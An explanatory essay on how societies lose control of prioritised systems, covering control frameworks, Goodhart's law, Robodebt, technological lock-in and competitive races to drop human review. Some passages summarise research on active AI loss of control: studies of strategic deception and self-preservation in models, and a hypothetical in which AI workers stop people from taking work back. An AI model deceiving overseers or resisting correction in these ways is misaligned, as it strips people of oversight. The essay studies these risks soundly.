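# Losing control of the systems a society puts first, and whether life with less control would be worth living

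## What it means to control a system, to delegate to it and to lose control of it

Societies build large systems for particular purposes, such as an army to deter attack or a power grid to keep homes and factories running. People have long worried that a society may put one of these systems ahead of its other aims, arrange jobs and budgets around it, and later be unable to redirect it even though most people would like to. For example, a country might expand its arms industry to meet a threat. When the threat recedes, the government would rather spend the money on hospitals. But by then whole towns depend on the contracts, the armed forces have planned around the equipment, and no minister can find a majority for closing a factory. The government still has all its legal powers, but it can no longer redirect the industry in practice.

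A prioritised system is one whose operation or growth a society puts ahead of other aims. The economy is prioritised when a government judges health or environmental measures first by their effect on growth. National defence is prioritised when military needs override the usual limits on spending or secrecy. Artificial intelligence (AI), software that performs tasks that otherwise need human judgement, is prioritised when a government or an industry treats faster progress as a given and expects safety review, energy supply and employment to adjust to it. Priority comes in degrees, and a government may put growth ahead of clean air but behind defence.

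A society can give a system priority without losing control of it. A country at war, for example, has good reason to put defence first, and it remains in control if it can lower that priority when the war ends.

### Control as setting and reaching goals

Discussion of "loss of control" in AI usually concerns whether people can constrain what the machine does. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from what people are trying to get done. It defines being in control as being able to set plausibly attainable goals and achieve them reliably, where a goal is a state of the world, or a set of such states, that someone desires. Success by luck is not reliable, so buying a ticket does not give anyone control over winning the lottery. The goal must also require some action, so humanity does not control the sunrise, which happens whatever people do. What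 is attainable depends on the means available and the period; a moon landing became attainable in the twentieth century. A farmer who has a great harvest but cannot cook still goes hungry, so on this view people's command over things does not by itself give them control.

Under this definition, people can lose control without any machine gaining it. For example, if forged, AI-generated evidence arrives faster than a court's judges can check it, the court may stop reaching sound verdicts even though no machine has replaced the judges.

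Chin and colleagues express the idea as a function f(g, s), where g is a goal and s is a system for pursuing it. The function returns "yes" when the goal is plausible and the system has a high chance of attaining it. A group is in control *of a particular goal* g if it has a system s available for which f(g, s) = yes, so a city can control its budget but not its housing costs. A group is in control *without qualification* if it only chooses pairs of goal and system for which the answer is yes.

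Read literally, the unqualified version could be satisfied by a group that dropped every ambition its existing systems do not serve. Chin and colleagues partly guard against this by counting a slide from productive goals to worse ones as a failure of control. But somebody has to judge which goals are worse, and people whose wishes have already adapted to a system are badly placed to do so.

Some theorists doubt that anyone can control social systems. Chin and colleagues discuss Watson and Brezovec, who argued in 2025 that political and other social systems follow their own internal logic, so outsiders can disturb them but never command them. Chin and colleagues reply that the alternative Watson and Brezovec recommend, observing how a system works and then shaping its conditions, comes very close to control in the broad sense. This is fair up to a point, since a government that uses subsidies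 to change what farmers grow has achieved its goal without giving any farmer an order. But the doubt still has some force if control has to work "reliably", because few political measures produce their intended result as regularly as a thermostat does.

### The four requirements in a city's water supply

Chin and colleagues name four things that anyone in control must have. They draw on cybernetics, the study of feedback and regulation in machines, living things and organisations, and use a thermostat and a delivery company as running examples. The same requirements apply to controlling a public system such as a city's water supply.

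The city must be able to *set goals and reset them*. The council may decide that every home should have safe water at a steady pressure. In a drought it may have to give up the steady pressure to protect the drinking water. Goals form a hierarchy, and giving up a lower one often saves a higher one. Chin and colleagues describe a tourist who refuses to change route in heavy traffic, misses the flight and loses the whole holiday. A deadlocked council fails this requirement, and so does one that still meets and votes but has signed a forty-year contract fixing how much water it must sell.

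It also needs *a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting*. Meters and laboratory tests measure the water; engineers compare the results with what they know of the network; crews open valves, adjust the chlorine and dig up pipes; then the meters and tests measure the water again. The loop can break at any point. If the city tests water only at the treatment works, it will miss lead from old pipes, mostly in the districts with the oldest housing, so its results will be biased as well as incomplete. Engineers with accurate readings may cling to a plan that the readings contradict, and a crew may do the right repair a day late.

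The third requirement is *enough capacity to meet disturbances*. Chin and colleagues take it from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, whose law of requisite variety (1956) holds that a regulator can keep an outcome within bounds only if its range of responses matches the range of disturbances. Capacity includes the strength and speed of a system's responses and the number of disturbances it can handle at once. A reservoir large enough for two dry years fails in the third, a weekly test cannot catch contamination that spreads in hours, and a utility that copes with one burst main may not cope with fifty in the same frost. Chin and colleagues also distinguish what a system could do from what it will do, since powerful pumps don't help if a cost rule keeps the operators from running them at full load.

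Finally, the system needs *aligned parts*. The water company, its contractors and its chemical suppliers all have their own goals, which need to agree with the city's only where they affect what the city is trying to do. A repair worker's plan to learn the guitar doesn't matter to the council, but a contract that pays for each leak closed does, because a contractor can earn the most by closing many small leaks and leaving the large one.

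The same failure often looks different depending on which requirement one considers. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986 after a rubber seal failed in cold weather, which suggests a lack of capacity. But Chin and colleagues point out that engineers had identified the risk and that managers launched under schedule pressure. They quote an official inquiry, which found that the drive for 24 flights a year had contributed to unsafe launch operations. On this reading the fault lay in alignment, since the aim of frequent launches had worked against the aim of safe ones. The diagnosis affects the remedy, because a better seal would have withstood the cold that morning but left the pressure to launch in place.

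Capacity and alignment also conflict. A council that scripts every action of its night-shift operators gains their obedience but loses their ability to handle an emergency the script doesn't cover. Chin and colleagues connect this with the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci's "control paradox", in which keeping control of a higher goal can require giving up control lower down.

### Delegation, and when it turns into loss

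Nobody can attend to every part of a large system, so anyone who controls one must delegate. Delegating means letting another person or a machine decide while keeping the power to take the decision back. The delivery company that Chin and colleagues describe sets routes, schedules and bonuses, and leaves the driving to its drivers. If a road closes, it can send the goods another way, and if a truck breaks down, it can send another truck.

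People have lost control of a system when they can no longer set its goals, correct it or take decisions back from it. How much they have delegated is a poor guide to whether this has happened. A city that lets software operate every valve in its water system has lost little control if it keeps trained staff who regularly practise using a manual override. But if a city has delegated only its water prices, under a contract it cannot afford to break, it has lost control of those prices.

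To take a decision back from a system, people need more than the formal right to do so. Someone has to notice that things are going wrong, know enough to decide differently, have another way of doing the work and have time to switch. Chin and colleagues therefore advise organisations to give AI systems responsibility in small, reversible steps, to step back when a system does worse than what it replaced, and to keep a fallback. The payments company Klarna took a larger step. It reported in 2024 that an AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer-service chats, and it cut its workforce. Service then deteriorated, especially in unusual cases, and the company admitted that it had gone too far and started hiring again. Klarna's early figures are self-reported and deserve some caution. The company could take the work back, at a cost, because there were still people to hire who could do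 it.

Some of the literature uses "delegated" in a stronger sense. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) summarise a classification by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in which a system under "delegated control" acts on its own estimate of what people would approve, without waiting for commands. Yampolskiy treats full delegation of this kind as loss of control. Under the definition above, it would be a loss only if people could no longer withdraw the arrangement, though a system that never waits for instructions makes withdrawal harder.

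Losing control isn't always harmful or permanent. A driver who skids on a wet road may recover and arrive on time. The *Titanic*, in another example from Chin and colleagues, could have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments but sank because five had flooded. The level at which control fails and the chance of recovering it therefore matter more than whether it fails. Uuk and colleagues describe a similar grading by severity (how many people a loss affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the consequences), with "strict" loss of control high on both.

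### Passive and active loss

Uuk and colleagues distinguish two kinds of loss of control, following the International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the risks of general-purpose AI. In passive loss, people hand important decisions to AI systems because of competition or because they trust the results, and the decisions then become so complex or opaque that review is impractical. In active loss, a system works against its overseers, for instance by deceiving them or resisting correction.

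Active loss depends on properties of the machine, some of which researchers can test for. Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies of eight such properties, including strategic deception and self-preservation, and judged the evidence for active loss "weakly plausible". The grade describes the strength and direction of the evidence and is not a probability. The studies cover models available up to mid-2025, more than a year behind current ones, so the grade is of limited use for judging current systems.

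Passive loss doesn't require a deceptive machine. Even an entirely obedient program can contribute to it, if the program's output has grown beyond what anyone could read and the staff who used to check it have moved to other work. Evidence about passive loss has to come largely from the study of institutions. Uuk and colleagues leave passive loss out of their assessment, but it is the main subject from here on. It may also make active loss easier, because overseers who have stopped reviewing a system's decisions would be slow to notice that the system had begun to evade them.

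### Whose control, and over what

A person who fears losing control may be thinking of control over their own life, their share in collective decisions, or humanity's control over technology. People control their own lives to the extent that they can decide where to live, what work to do and whom to spend time with, and can act on those decisions. A voter shares in collective decisions by taking part in the procedure and through whatever influence comes from arguing, organising or refusing to cooperate, but one voter among ten million almost never settles an election. Humanity controls technology to the extent that people together can decide which technologies to develop, how fast, and when to stop.

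A person can have much of one kind of control and little of another. A prosperous shopkeeper under a dictatorship may arrange her days as she likes but have no say over the law. Citizens of a working democracy may govern their schools and roads while firms in other countries determine how fast a technology develops. Humans could even go on directing technology only in the sense that a few people direct it and nearly everyone else is shut out. Anyone who claims that "we" are losing control therefore needs to say who has lost control of what.

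Chin and colleagues make a related division by asking who is in control: an individual, a coordinated group such as a company or a state, or humanity. Unlike the other two, humanity has no central authority, no explicit goals and no loop that anyone designed, but it has still acted as a unit. For example, after scientists detected the thinning of the ozone layer, governments agreed to ban the chlorofluorocarbons responsible, and the layer has gradually begun to recover. Control at one scale can also grow at the expense of control at another, as when a government uses AI to restrict what its citizens may say. It is a separate question whether control at any of these scales is valuable in itself or only for what it brings.

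### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the idea of passive loss to civilisation as a whole. They argue that incremental improvements in AI could permanently end human influence over the economy, culture and the state, without a sudden leap in capability or any coordinated bid for power by machines. In their account, these institutions serve people tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the institutions have always needed human work and thought. If machines become more competitive than people in almost every role, both kinds of influence weaken, and a loss in one domain aggravates losses in the others. Disempowerment, the loss of influence over resources and outcomes, may be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off, and may even grow richer, but have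 less influence over where the economy or culture is heading. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure basic needs, for example because AI systems outcompete them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment in the economy an enormous loss of human potential, even if living standards do not fall, but say more cautiously that relative disempowerment in culture is not obviously bad in itself. They argue from mechanisms and do not report a measured decline, and much of their argument depends on the premise that machines will displace people from nearly all roles, not just many.

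### Earlier forms of the idea

The worry is much older than AI. In *Darwin among the Machines* (1863), the English writer Samuel Butler proposed that machines evolve as species do, and that the people who tend them would end up in the position of domestic animals. E. M. Forster added the loss of understanding in his story *The Machine Stops* (1909). Its characters live in underground cells served by a worldwide Machine, and they cannot save it when it decays because nobody understands the whole of it any longer. In *La Technique* (1954), the French sociologist Jacques Ellul extended the worry from machines to every method that people adopt for its efficiency, in offices and governments as well as factories. He argued that the search for the most efficient method had come to determine people's choices. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in *Some Moral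 and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that when a machine acts too fast for people to intervene, they should be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner described "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their ends to suit the means they already have.

*The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* (Elkus, 2019) explains how Wiener and Winner point to different remedies. Wiener compared the problem to a game in which a designed player learns to beat its designer. This can happen wherever someone can list the legal moves, score them by a clear criterion and let the player adjust its play to score higher. Engineers who accept that picture look for better ways to specify what a machine should do. On Elkus's reading of Winner, better specification may not help, because people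 take up a technology to improve their lives, come to depend on it and end up serving its upkeep. Elkus gives the example of armed forces that adopt information technology in order to decentralise. Generals then use the video links to command corporals directly, the fragility of the network makes commanders more cautious, and as combat speeds up, analysts advise handing still more decisions to machines. No machine in this example deliberately acts against anyone, and each step looks reasonable to the people who take it. The essay offers no figures for any of this, so it is better read as a sketch of a mechanism than as a finding about armies.

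## How a system that was put first becomes hard to steer or replace

When a government puts something first, officials pick a quantity to measure progress and reward people for raising it. Ministers come to judge the economy by its growth rate and schools by their exam results. Such a number is a proxy target, a measurable quantity that people pursue in place of what they want. While it rises, things that nobody measures may get worse. By the time someone proves this, the system may be as hard to redirect as an arms industry that whole towns depend on.

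### When a number takes the place of the aim

The economist Charles Goodhart described the problem in 1975, while working at the Bank of England. The Bank had hoped to steer the economy using statistical links between interest rates and the money supply, and Goodhart remarked that such links tend to break down once policymakers rely on them for control. People now use "Goodhart's law" more broadly, as the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern did in 1997, to mean that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

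David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can fail when it is used as a target, which a target for hospital waiting times can illustrate. The hospital with the shortest waits this year may simply have been lucky. Moderately short waits may go with good care, while extremely short ones mean that doctors are rushing. Short waits may be a result of ample staffing, in which case cutting the waits directly adds no nurses. Only the fourth way involves cheating, as when managers keep patients outside in ambulances so that the clock starts later.

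Suppose a school divides 100 units of effort between exam technique, which inspectors measure, and curiosity, which they don't. Suppose also that each is worth little without the other, so the true value of the schooling is the product of the two. An even split gives 50 × 50 = 2,500. If the school moves to 90 units of exam technique and 10 of curiosity, the value falls to 900, and at 100 and 0 it is zero, even though exam results improve at every step. But if the school had started with 10 units of exam technique and 90 of curiosity, a target for exam results would have raised the value from 900 until the split was even. Early success is therefore weak evidence that a target is safe to keep.

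Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when a loss of this kind is bound to happen. They describe the world by L attributes, which together cover everything a person cares about. The person's utility U(s) rises with each attribute of the state s. Limited resources impose a constraint C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with each attribute. A machine receives a proxy for this utility that depends on only J < L of the attributes, and it keeps raising the proxy as far as resources allow. Their first theorem states that if this process converges, every attribute outside the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy.

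The lowest possible value may be tolerable, so a second theorem gives the conditions for disaster. Disaster here means that pursuing any continuous, increasing proxy that leaves something out will eventually bring utility down to or below any given level u, however low, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this happens if and only if, for every u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact, which here means closed and bounded. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad.

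The condition would fail if the value of schooling were the sum of exam technique and curiosity instead of their product. Every split of the 100 units would then be worth 100, and the school could give up all of one for the other without losing value. Under some further assumptions, the condition holds when each extra unit of a good adds less value for the resources it uses than the unit before. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that ranks content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The highest possible total is 20, with each at 5. A ranking that maximises only revenue and engagement brings both to about 7.1 and leaves nothing for the other two, for a total of about 14.1.

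The theorem concerns a fixed target pursued without limit. It does not predict when the harm will occur, and most institutions stop well short of such pursuit because staff get tired, budgets run out or a court intervenes. The theorem also suggests two remedies. Designers could forbid the machine to alter anything outside the proxy, but they would need to know what those other things are. Or people could revise the target at regular intervals. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that revision guarantees improvement, up to a point, if each new target covers what currently matters most, the machine wastes nothing, and it changes the world slowly compared with the time people take to react. Revision also requires that people can still change the target.

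In the first part of *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano imagined a society that gradually loses the ability to steer its systems. Trial and error works well for any goal that someone can measure quickly. A campaigner can test many messages to find the one that wins a person's vote, but no such test shows whether the vote helped to create the society that the person wants. Machine learning, in which software improves by trying many strategies and keeping those that score well, makes measurable goals even easier to pursue relative to other goals. A police force that aims to reduce complaints and increase people's reported sense of security might at first police better, and later hide its failures and suppress complaints. For a while, people would notice such problems and correct the targets. But as the systems grew more complex, the corrections would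 themselves need automated trial and error, judged by some other convenient measure. Christiano thinks people might never agree that things have gone wrong, partly because many of them really would be getting richer.

In the comments on Christiano's essay, Carl Shulman objected that such a halfway state would not last. If AI systems served people's wishes fairly well, people would use them to undo the damage, and if people had lost the power to undo it, the loss would soon be nearly total. Christiano accepted that the phase might be short in calendar time, but he considered it the last period in which anyone could still act. His median expectation was that people would avoid catastrophe. Neither could point to an example, because the AI systems they were discussing did not exist. The harm caused by targets in ordinary government departments is easier to document.

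### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used an automated process, which became known as Robodebt, to demand money from people who had received welfare payments. Many of them owed nothing. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) investigated it, and *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces the Commission's overview.

The Australian government had made budget control one of its first priorities. In late 2014, employees of the Department of Human Services, which paid out benefits, proposed to save money by comparing what recipients had declared with tax records to find overpayments. The government expected the package containing this measure to save 1.7 billion Australian dollars over five years. Officials later extended the scheme to more years, and AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down* puts the eventual savings goal at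 $4.7 billion.

Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax records gave the total an employer had paid over a longer period, often the whole year. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's investigation of six people the Royal Commission had referred, describes the calculation. The software divided the annual total evenly across the year's fortnights and compared each share with what the person had declared. If the share was larger, the department asked the person to prove they had not under-reported their income. If they did not, it treated the difference as undeclared income and demanded the corresponding benefit back, often with a 10 per cent penalty.

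Suppose a student earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then studies and draws benefit for the other half while earning nothing. The annual total of $26,000 averages $1,000 a fortnight. The software would treat the student as having concealed $1,000 in each of the thirteen fortnights on benefit, although every declaration was correct. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an article in The Conversation by the writer of an expert report for the Royal Commission, explains that averaging suits students especially badly because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

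Compliance officers had previously checked about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year by hand and asked employers for details. The new plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, with minimal staff involvement. The department left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. From September 2016 it sent 20,000 notices a week. By late January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had been subject to the online process.

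Officials had warnings before the scheme began. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A minute to ministers in February 2015 noted that the law would need to change. The proposal that went to cabinet the next month left out averaging and falsely claimed that the way income was assessed would not change. When the notices went out, newspapers reported demonstrably wrong debts and a young man's suicide, and the national body for welfare organisations wrote to the minister about the errors.

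Several institutions could have stopped the scheme at that point. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, looked into it in 2017, but officials gave him a false account of the legal advice. He reported that the debts were accurate based on the information available, and ministers then cited his report against their critics. The appeals tribunal set aside individual debts because averaging could not prove them, but it did not publish decisions at that level, and the department corrected each case and otherwise ignored the rulings. In August 2018 an outside law firm drafted an opinion that the method was not permissible, but the department that had requested it never had it finalised.

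Two recipients took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, the department recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the proceedings, but it also asked the Solicitor-General for an opinion. He advised that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence. The government settled the second case, the court declared averaging insufficient, and in November 2019 the minister announced that the department would stop relying on it alone. The government later refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts. *Accountability and justice*, from an earlier inquiry, gives slightly different estimates of $1.73 billion in debts against about 433,000 people. According to AAP, the scheme saved $406 million and cost $971 million.

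Goodhart's law only partly explains Robodebt. Averaging was a bad measure of fortnightly income from the start, and concealment caused much of the harm. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues while the cabinet submission was being prepared and that another had misled the Ombudsman; it cleared the other four people it investigated. But the savings target helps to explain why people behaved as they did. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) repeats the commissioner's remark about how far public servants would go to oblige ministers "on a quest for savings". A change in the law would have met public opposition, and more telephone staff and manual checks would have used up the savings. The forecast left out wrong debts and the distress they caused.

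The government did not depend on the scheme and could stop averaging with an announcement. It still took four years, because the people with the authority to stop it either did not learn what the lawyers and tribunals had concluded or preferred not to act on it. A system that has run for decades may be hard to stop even when everyone knows what is wrong with it.

### Why correction comes late and costs more

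David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained how technologies become hard to change in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. Once they know, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. He recalled that in the early years of motoring a British royal commission thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. By the time congestion and air pollution were obvious, people had built towns around the car.

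The economist Brian Arthur modelled how a technology becomes entrenched in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In his model, two technologies compete, and each becomes more useful as more people adopt it, because users learn from one another and suppliers improve it. In the simplest version, everyone has the same tastes, and a newcomer's gain from a technology depends on how many people already use it.

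| People already using it | Gain from A | Gain from B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 10 | 11 | 7 |
| 30 | 13 | 13 |
| 50 | 15 | 19 |

The first person chooses A because it offers 10 and B offers only 4. That choice makes A slightly better and leaves B at 4, so the second person also chooses A, as does everyone after that. Once fifty people have chosen A, a newcomer gets 15 from it, although B would have offered 19 if the same fifty had chosen it instead. Each person chose sensibly, but none of them can fix the result alone, because a person who switches alone gets only 4. About 37 people would have to switch together before B gave them the 15 they now get from A.

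In a second version, people have different tastes and chance decides the outcome. Suppose half of all buyers gain 10 from A and 7 from B, the other half gain 7 from A and 10 from B, and every earlier sale of a technology adds 1 to its value. Buyers arrive in random order. As long as sales stay close, each buys their favourite. But if B gets four sales ahead, even a buyer who prefers A gains more from B (7 + 4 = 11, against 10), and from then on everybody buys B. On average, one technology or the other takes over the market after sixteen buyers, and in one case out of eight it takes only four. A small subsidy or a military order at the beginning can therefore decide which technology wins, while the same subsidy a hundred buyers later would have no effect.

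Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubted that societies often get stuck with the worse technology in this way. The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard, which supposedly beat a faster layout patented by August Dvorak in the 1930s. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), they traced much of the evidence for Dvorak's layout to trials in which he seems to have been involved, and they cited a 1956 US government test whose results did not justify retraining typists. In *Path Dependence, Lock-in, and History* (1995), they argued that a choice is an economic failure only if a better one was feasible at a reasonable cost and people could have known so at the time. They considered proven cases rare, since whoever owns the better technology can profit by discounting it, renting it out or signing up many customers at once.

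This is a good reason to distrust stories about inferior systems winning, but it does not make leaving a system any easier. Liebowitz and Margolis would count it as efficient to stay if switching costs more than it gains. Whether or not the original choice was sound, the people who stay may still have lost the ability to change course, which will matter when their needs change. The profit motive also does less to encourage switching where nobody owns the alternative, as with a tax code or a country's road rules. A government can sometimes make everyone move together. Sweden switched all its traffic from the left to the right on a single morning in 1967, after years of preparation.

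Arthur looked at buyers choosing between products, but the historian Thomas Hughes was more interested in the engineers, investors and officials whose careers come to depend on a system. He argued in *Technological Momentum* (1994) that as a system matures, society shapes it less and it shapes society more. During the First World War the German chemical firm BASF built up high-pressure plants and expertise to make ammonia for explosives. After the war it looked for other uses for them and eventually settled on making petrol from coal. When cheap oil made that petrol unprofitable, IG Farben, the combine BASF had joined, turned to the new Nazi government, which guaranteed a price for the petrol in 1933. Hughes thought momentum could be overcome. In the 1970s, higher oil prices, foreign competition and environmental laws together pushed American carmakers towards smaller and cleaner cars.

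Christiano made a similar argument about AI on AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research. If people had delegated their work to an illustrative 100 billion AI workers, they would have no other way to get it done, and the AI workers could stop them from trying. Almost everyone doing anything in the world would oppose going back, and most of them would be machines. His scenario differs from Hughes's cases because the engineers and investors behind synthetic petrol were people, whom a government could retrain, compensate or outvote.

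### Whether anyone had control to lose

In *Are We Losing Control?*, Edward Lee, an engineer who has written software for some forty years, argues that the worry is mistaken because "we never had control, and we can't lose what we don't have". He compares the development of technology to biological evolution. He quotes the French philosopher Alain on the fishing boats of Brittany, where builders copy the boats that come back and the bad ones sink, so in a sense the sea designs the boats. Lee argues that software engineers similarly supply variations, while existing tools, users and the surrounding culture determine which of them spread. He thinks privacy laws have achieved little beyond small print and annoying pop-ups because they assume that companies decide what a technology becomes.

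Lee is right that no one planned the internet or the car economy as a whole, and that a designer's intentions are a poor guide to what an invention will do. But his conclusion requires a very demanding idea of control, close to complete design in advance. He himself recommends incentives, penalties and public education, and says that gentle nudging can redirect even a supertanker. Chin and colleagues' reply to Watson and Brezovec applies to Lee too: steering of this kind counts as control if it works reliably. The boats of Brittany also give his case little support, because a harbour authority that turned away unsafe boats would change which designs builders copied.

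The ability to nudge can also grow or shrink. Australia could end income averaging in a day, but no government could end its country's reliance on cars or electricity so quickly. If people move from a system they can easily end to one they can't, they have lost some of their ability to steer, even if they never designed either system. Lee's argument works better against a nostalgic version of the worry, in which humanity once chose its technologies together and only recently lost control of them.

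### What keeps a system replaceable

Collingridge concluded that people should prefer choices they can correct later, because they foresee the effects of technology so badly. One way is to keep a *fallback*, an alternative that is ready to do the same work. In Arthur's example, a government might keep 20 of the 50 users on technology B. Assuming that existing users gain as much as newcomers, the 30 users of A would then gain 13 each and the 20 users of B would gain 10 each, whereas all 50 could have gained 15 each from A. Keeping B in use would therefore reduce the total benefit by about a fifth. That loss may be worth accepting if A later proves dangerous, but it is a waste otherwise.

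A fallback also needs people who can operate it. The US Naval Academy went back to teaching officers to navigate by the stars in 2015, about a decade after dropping the subject, partly out of concern that an attacker could disable satellite navigation. Keeping such skills takes training time and wages for work that a machine does faster. The skills also fade without practice, especially among people who only watch the machine.

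*Expiry dates* require supporters of an arrangement to win a vote to keep it, instead of requiring opponents to win one to end it. When the US Congress expanded surveillance powers in 2001, it set several of them to expire at the end of 2005. It then renewed them repeatedly, and some lapsed only in 2020. An expiry date guarantees legislators a chance to reconsider a system, but they will usually renew one they depend on. Expiry dates also make investors reluctant to build anything that will not pay off before the next renewal, and a useful law may lapse because a legislature is deadlocked.

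*Staged adoption* means the small, reversible steps that Chin and colleagues recommend, and it puts into practice Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's requirement that a machine should not outpace the people who revise its target. The department introduced Robodebt in stages, with pilots in 2015 and a limited release the following year. Only about 40 per cent of people in the pilots made contact, so anyone who had studied the results could have predicted that most recipients would end up with debts based on averages. But the department went ahead without a proper evaluation, so the stages delayed the harm without preventing it. A trial is useful only if someone has the authority to stop the expansion when the results are bad. Even then, some harms appear only when nearly everyone uses a system, and introducing a system slowly also harms people if it is safer than the one it replaces.

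The Royal Commission recommended measures that would make faults in automated government decisions easier to find. They included a clear way for people to have a decision reviewed, publication of the rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them, and a body with the power to audit them. These measures take up officials' time, and publishing the rules can help people who want to get round them. Like fallbacks and practice drills, the measures cost money every year but show their value only when something goes wrong. A manager with a savings target will be tempted to cut them first, and a firm whose competitors do without them may feel it has no choice but to do the same.

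## How competition pushes firms and governments to hand over decisions

Human review of automated decisions takes time and money, so a company that pays for it is at a disadvantage against one that doesn't, at least until something goes wrong. Even if the managers of both companies want people to stay in charge, they may make a series of sensible decisions that ends with nobody checking the software.

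### Two lenders and a penalty

Suppose two firms use software to approve or refuse loans. Each must decide whether to keep employing people who review the software's decisions. The table shows how well each firm does, counting both its profits and the value its managers place on being able to catch mistakes. Firm A's result comes first.

| | B keeps review | B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps review** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
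| **A drops review** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps review, A gets 3 by keeping it too and 4 by dropping it, because dropping it lets A offer cheaper and faster loans. If B drops review, A gets 1 by keeping it and 2 by dropping it. Each firm therefore gains 1 by dropping review, whatever the other does. Both drop it and get 2, though each would get 3 if both kept it. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Wiser managers with the same payoffs would make the same choice.

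A regulator can change the result by fining any firm that drops review. With a fine of 1.5, a firm that drops review gets 2.5 if its rival keeps it and 0.5 if its rival drops it, compared with 3 and 1 for keeping it. Any fine above 1 works, because a firm gains 1 by dropping review. With a smaller fine, both firms still drop review and pay the fine. If inspectors catch only one offender in four, the fine has to exceed 4. It also has to apply to both firms. If the law binds only A, A keeps review and gets 1 while B drops it and gets 4. A firm that would welcome a rule for everybody therefore has good reason to oppose one that covers only itself.

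Firms that compete year after year can sometimes keep review in place without a regulator. Suppose each of two firms keeps review as long as the other does, and drops it for good once the other does. A firm that breaks this arrangement gains 1 in the first year and loses 1 in every year after that. Breaking it leaves a firm worse off if there is always a better than even chance that the competition will last another year. But each firm must be able to see what the other is doing, and the threat of later losses does little to deter a firm that expects to drive its rival out of business first.

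Not everyone accepts these payoffs as a picture of AI development. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) show that the usual case for countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that could do most of the intellectual work people do, has the form of a prisoner's dilemma. They reject that case because they think racing sacrifices safety, its supporters may overestimate the prize, and it makes opponents more likely to race as well. In the lenders' case, if accidents reduced the gain from being the only firm without review from 4 to 2.5, each firm would do best by copying the other. It would keep review whenever it thought the chance that its rival would keep it was above two-thirds, so the firms would need reassurance about each other more than fines.

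### A race for a single prize

The lenders share a market, but the winner of a race to invent something may take most of the benefit. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race between n teams, each hoping to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions always slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind which team succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

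The calculation is simplest if no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to the team than letting a rival win, so the cut brings an expected gain of ε × se/μ. The cut also costs ε/n, because the team runs an extra risk ε of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. The teams stop cutting when gain and cost are equal, which gives

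s = μ/(en), or s = 1 if μ is at least en.

Safety therefore falls as rivals become more numerous or more hostile. It rises with μ, because a team gains little by skimping on precautions when ability decides the race.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger generally increases when teams know more about capabilities. For μ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

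| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

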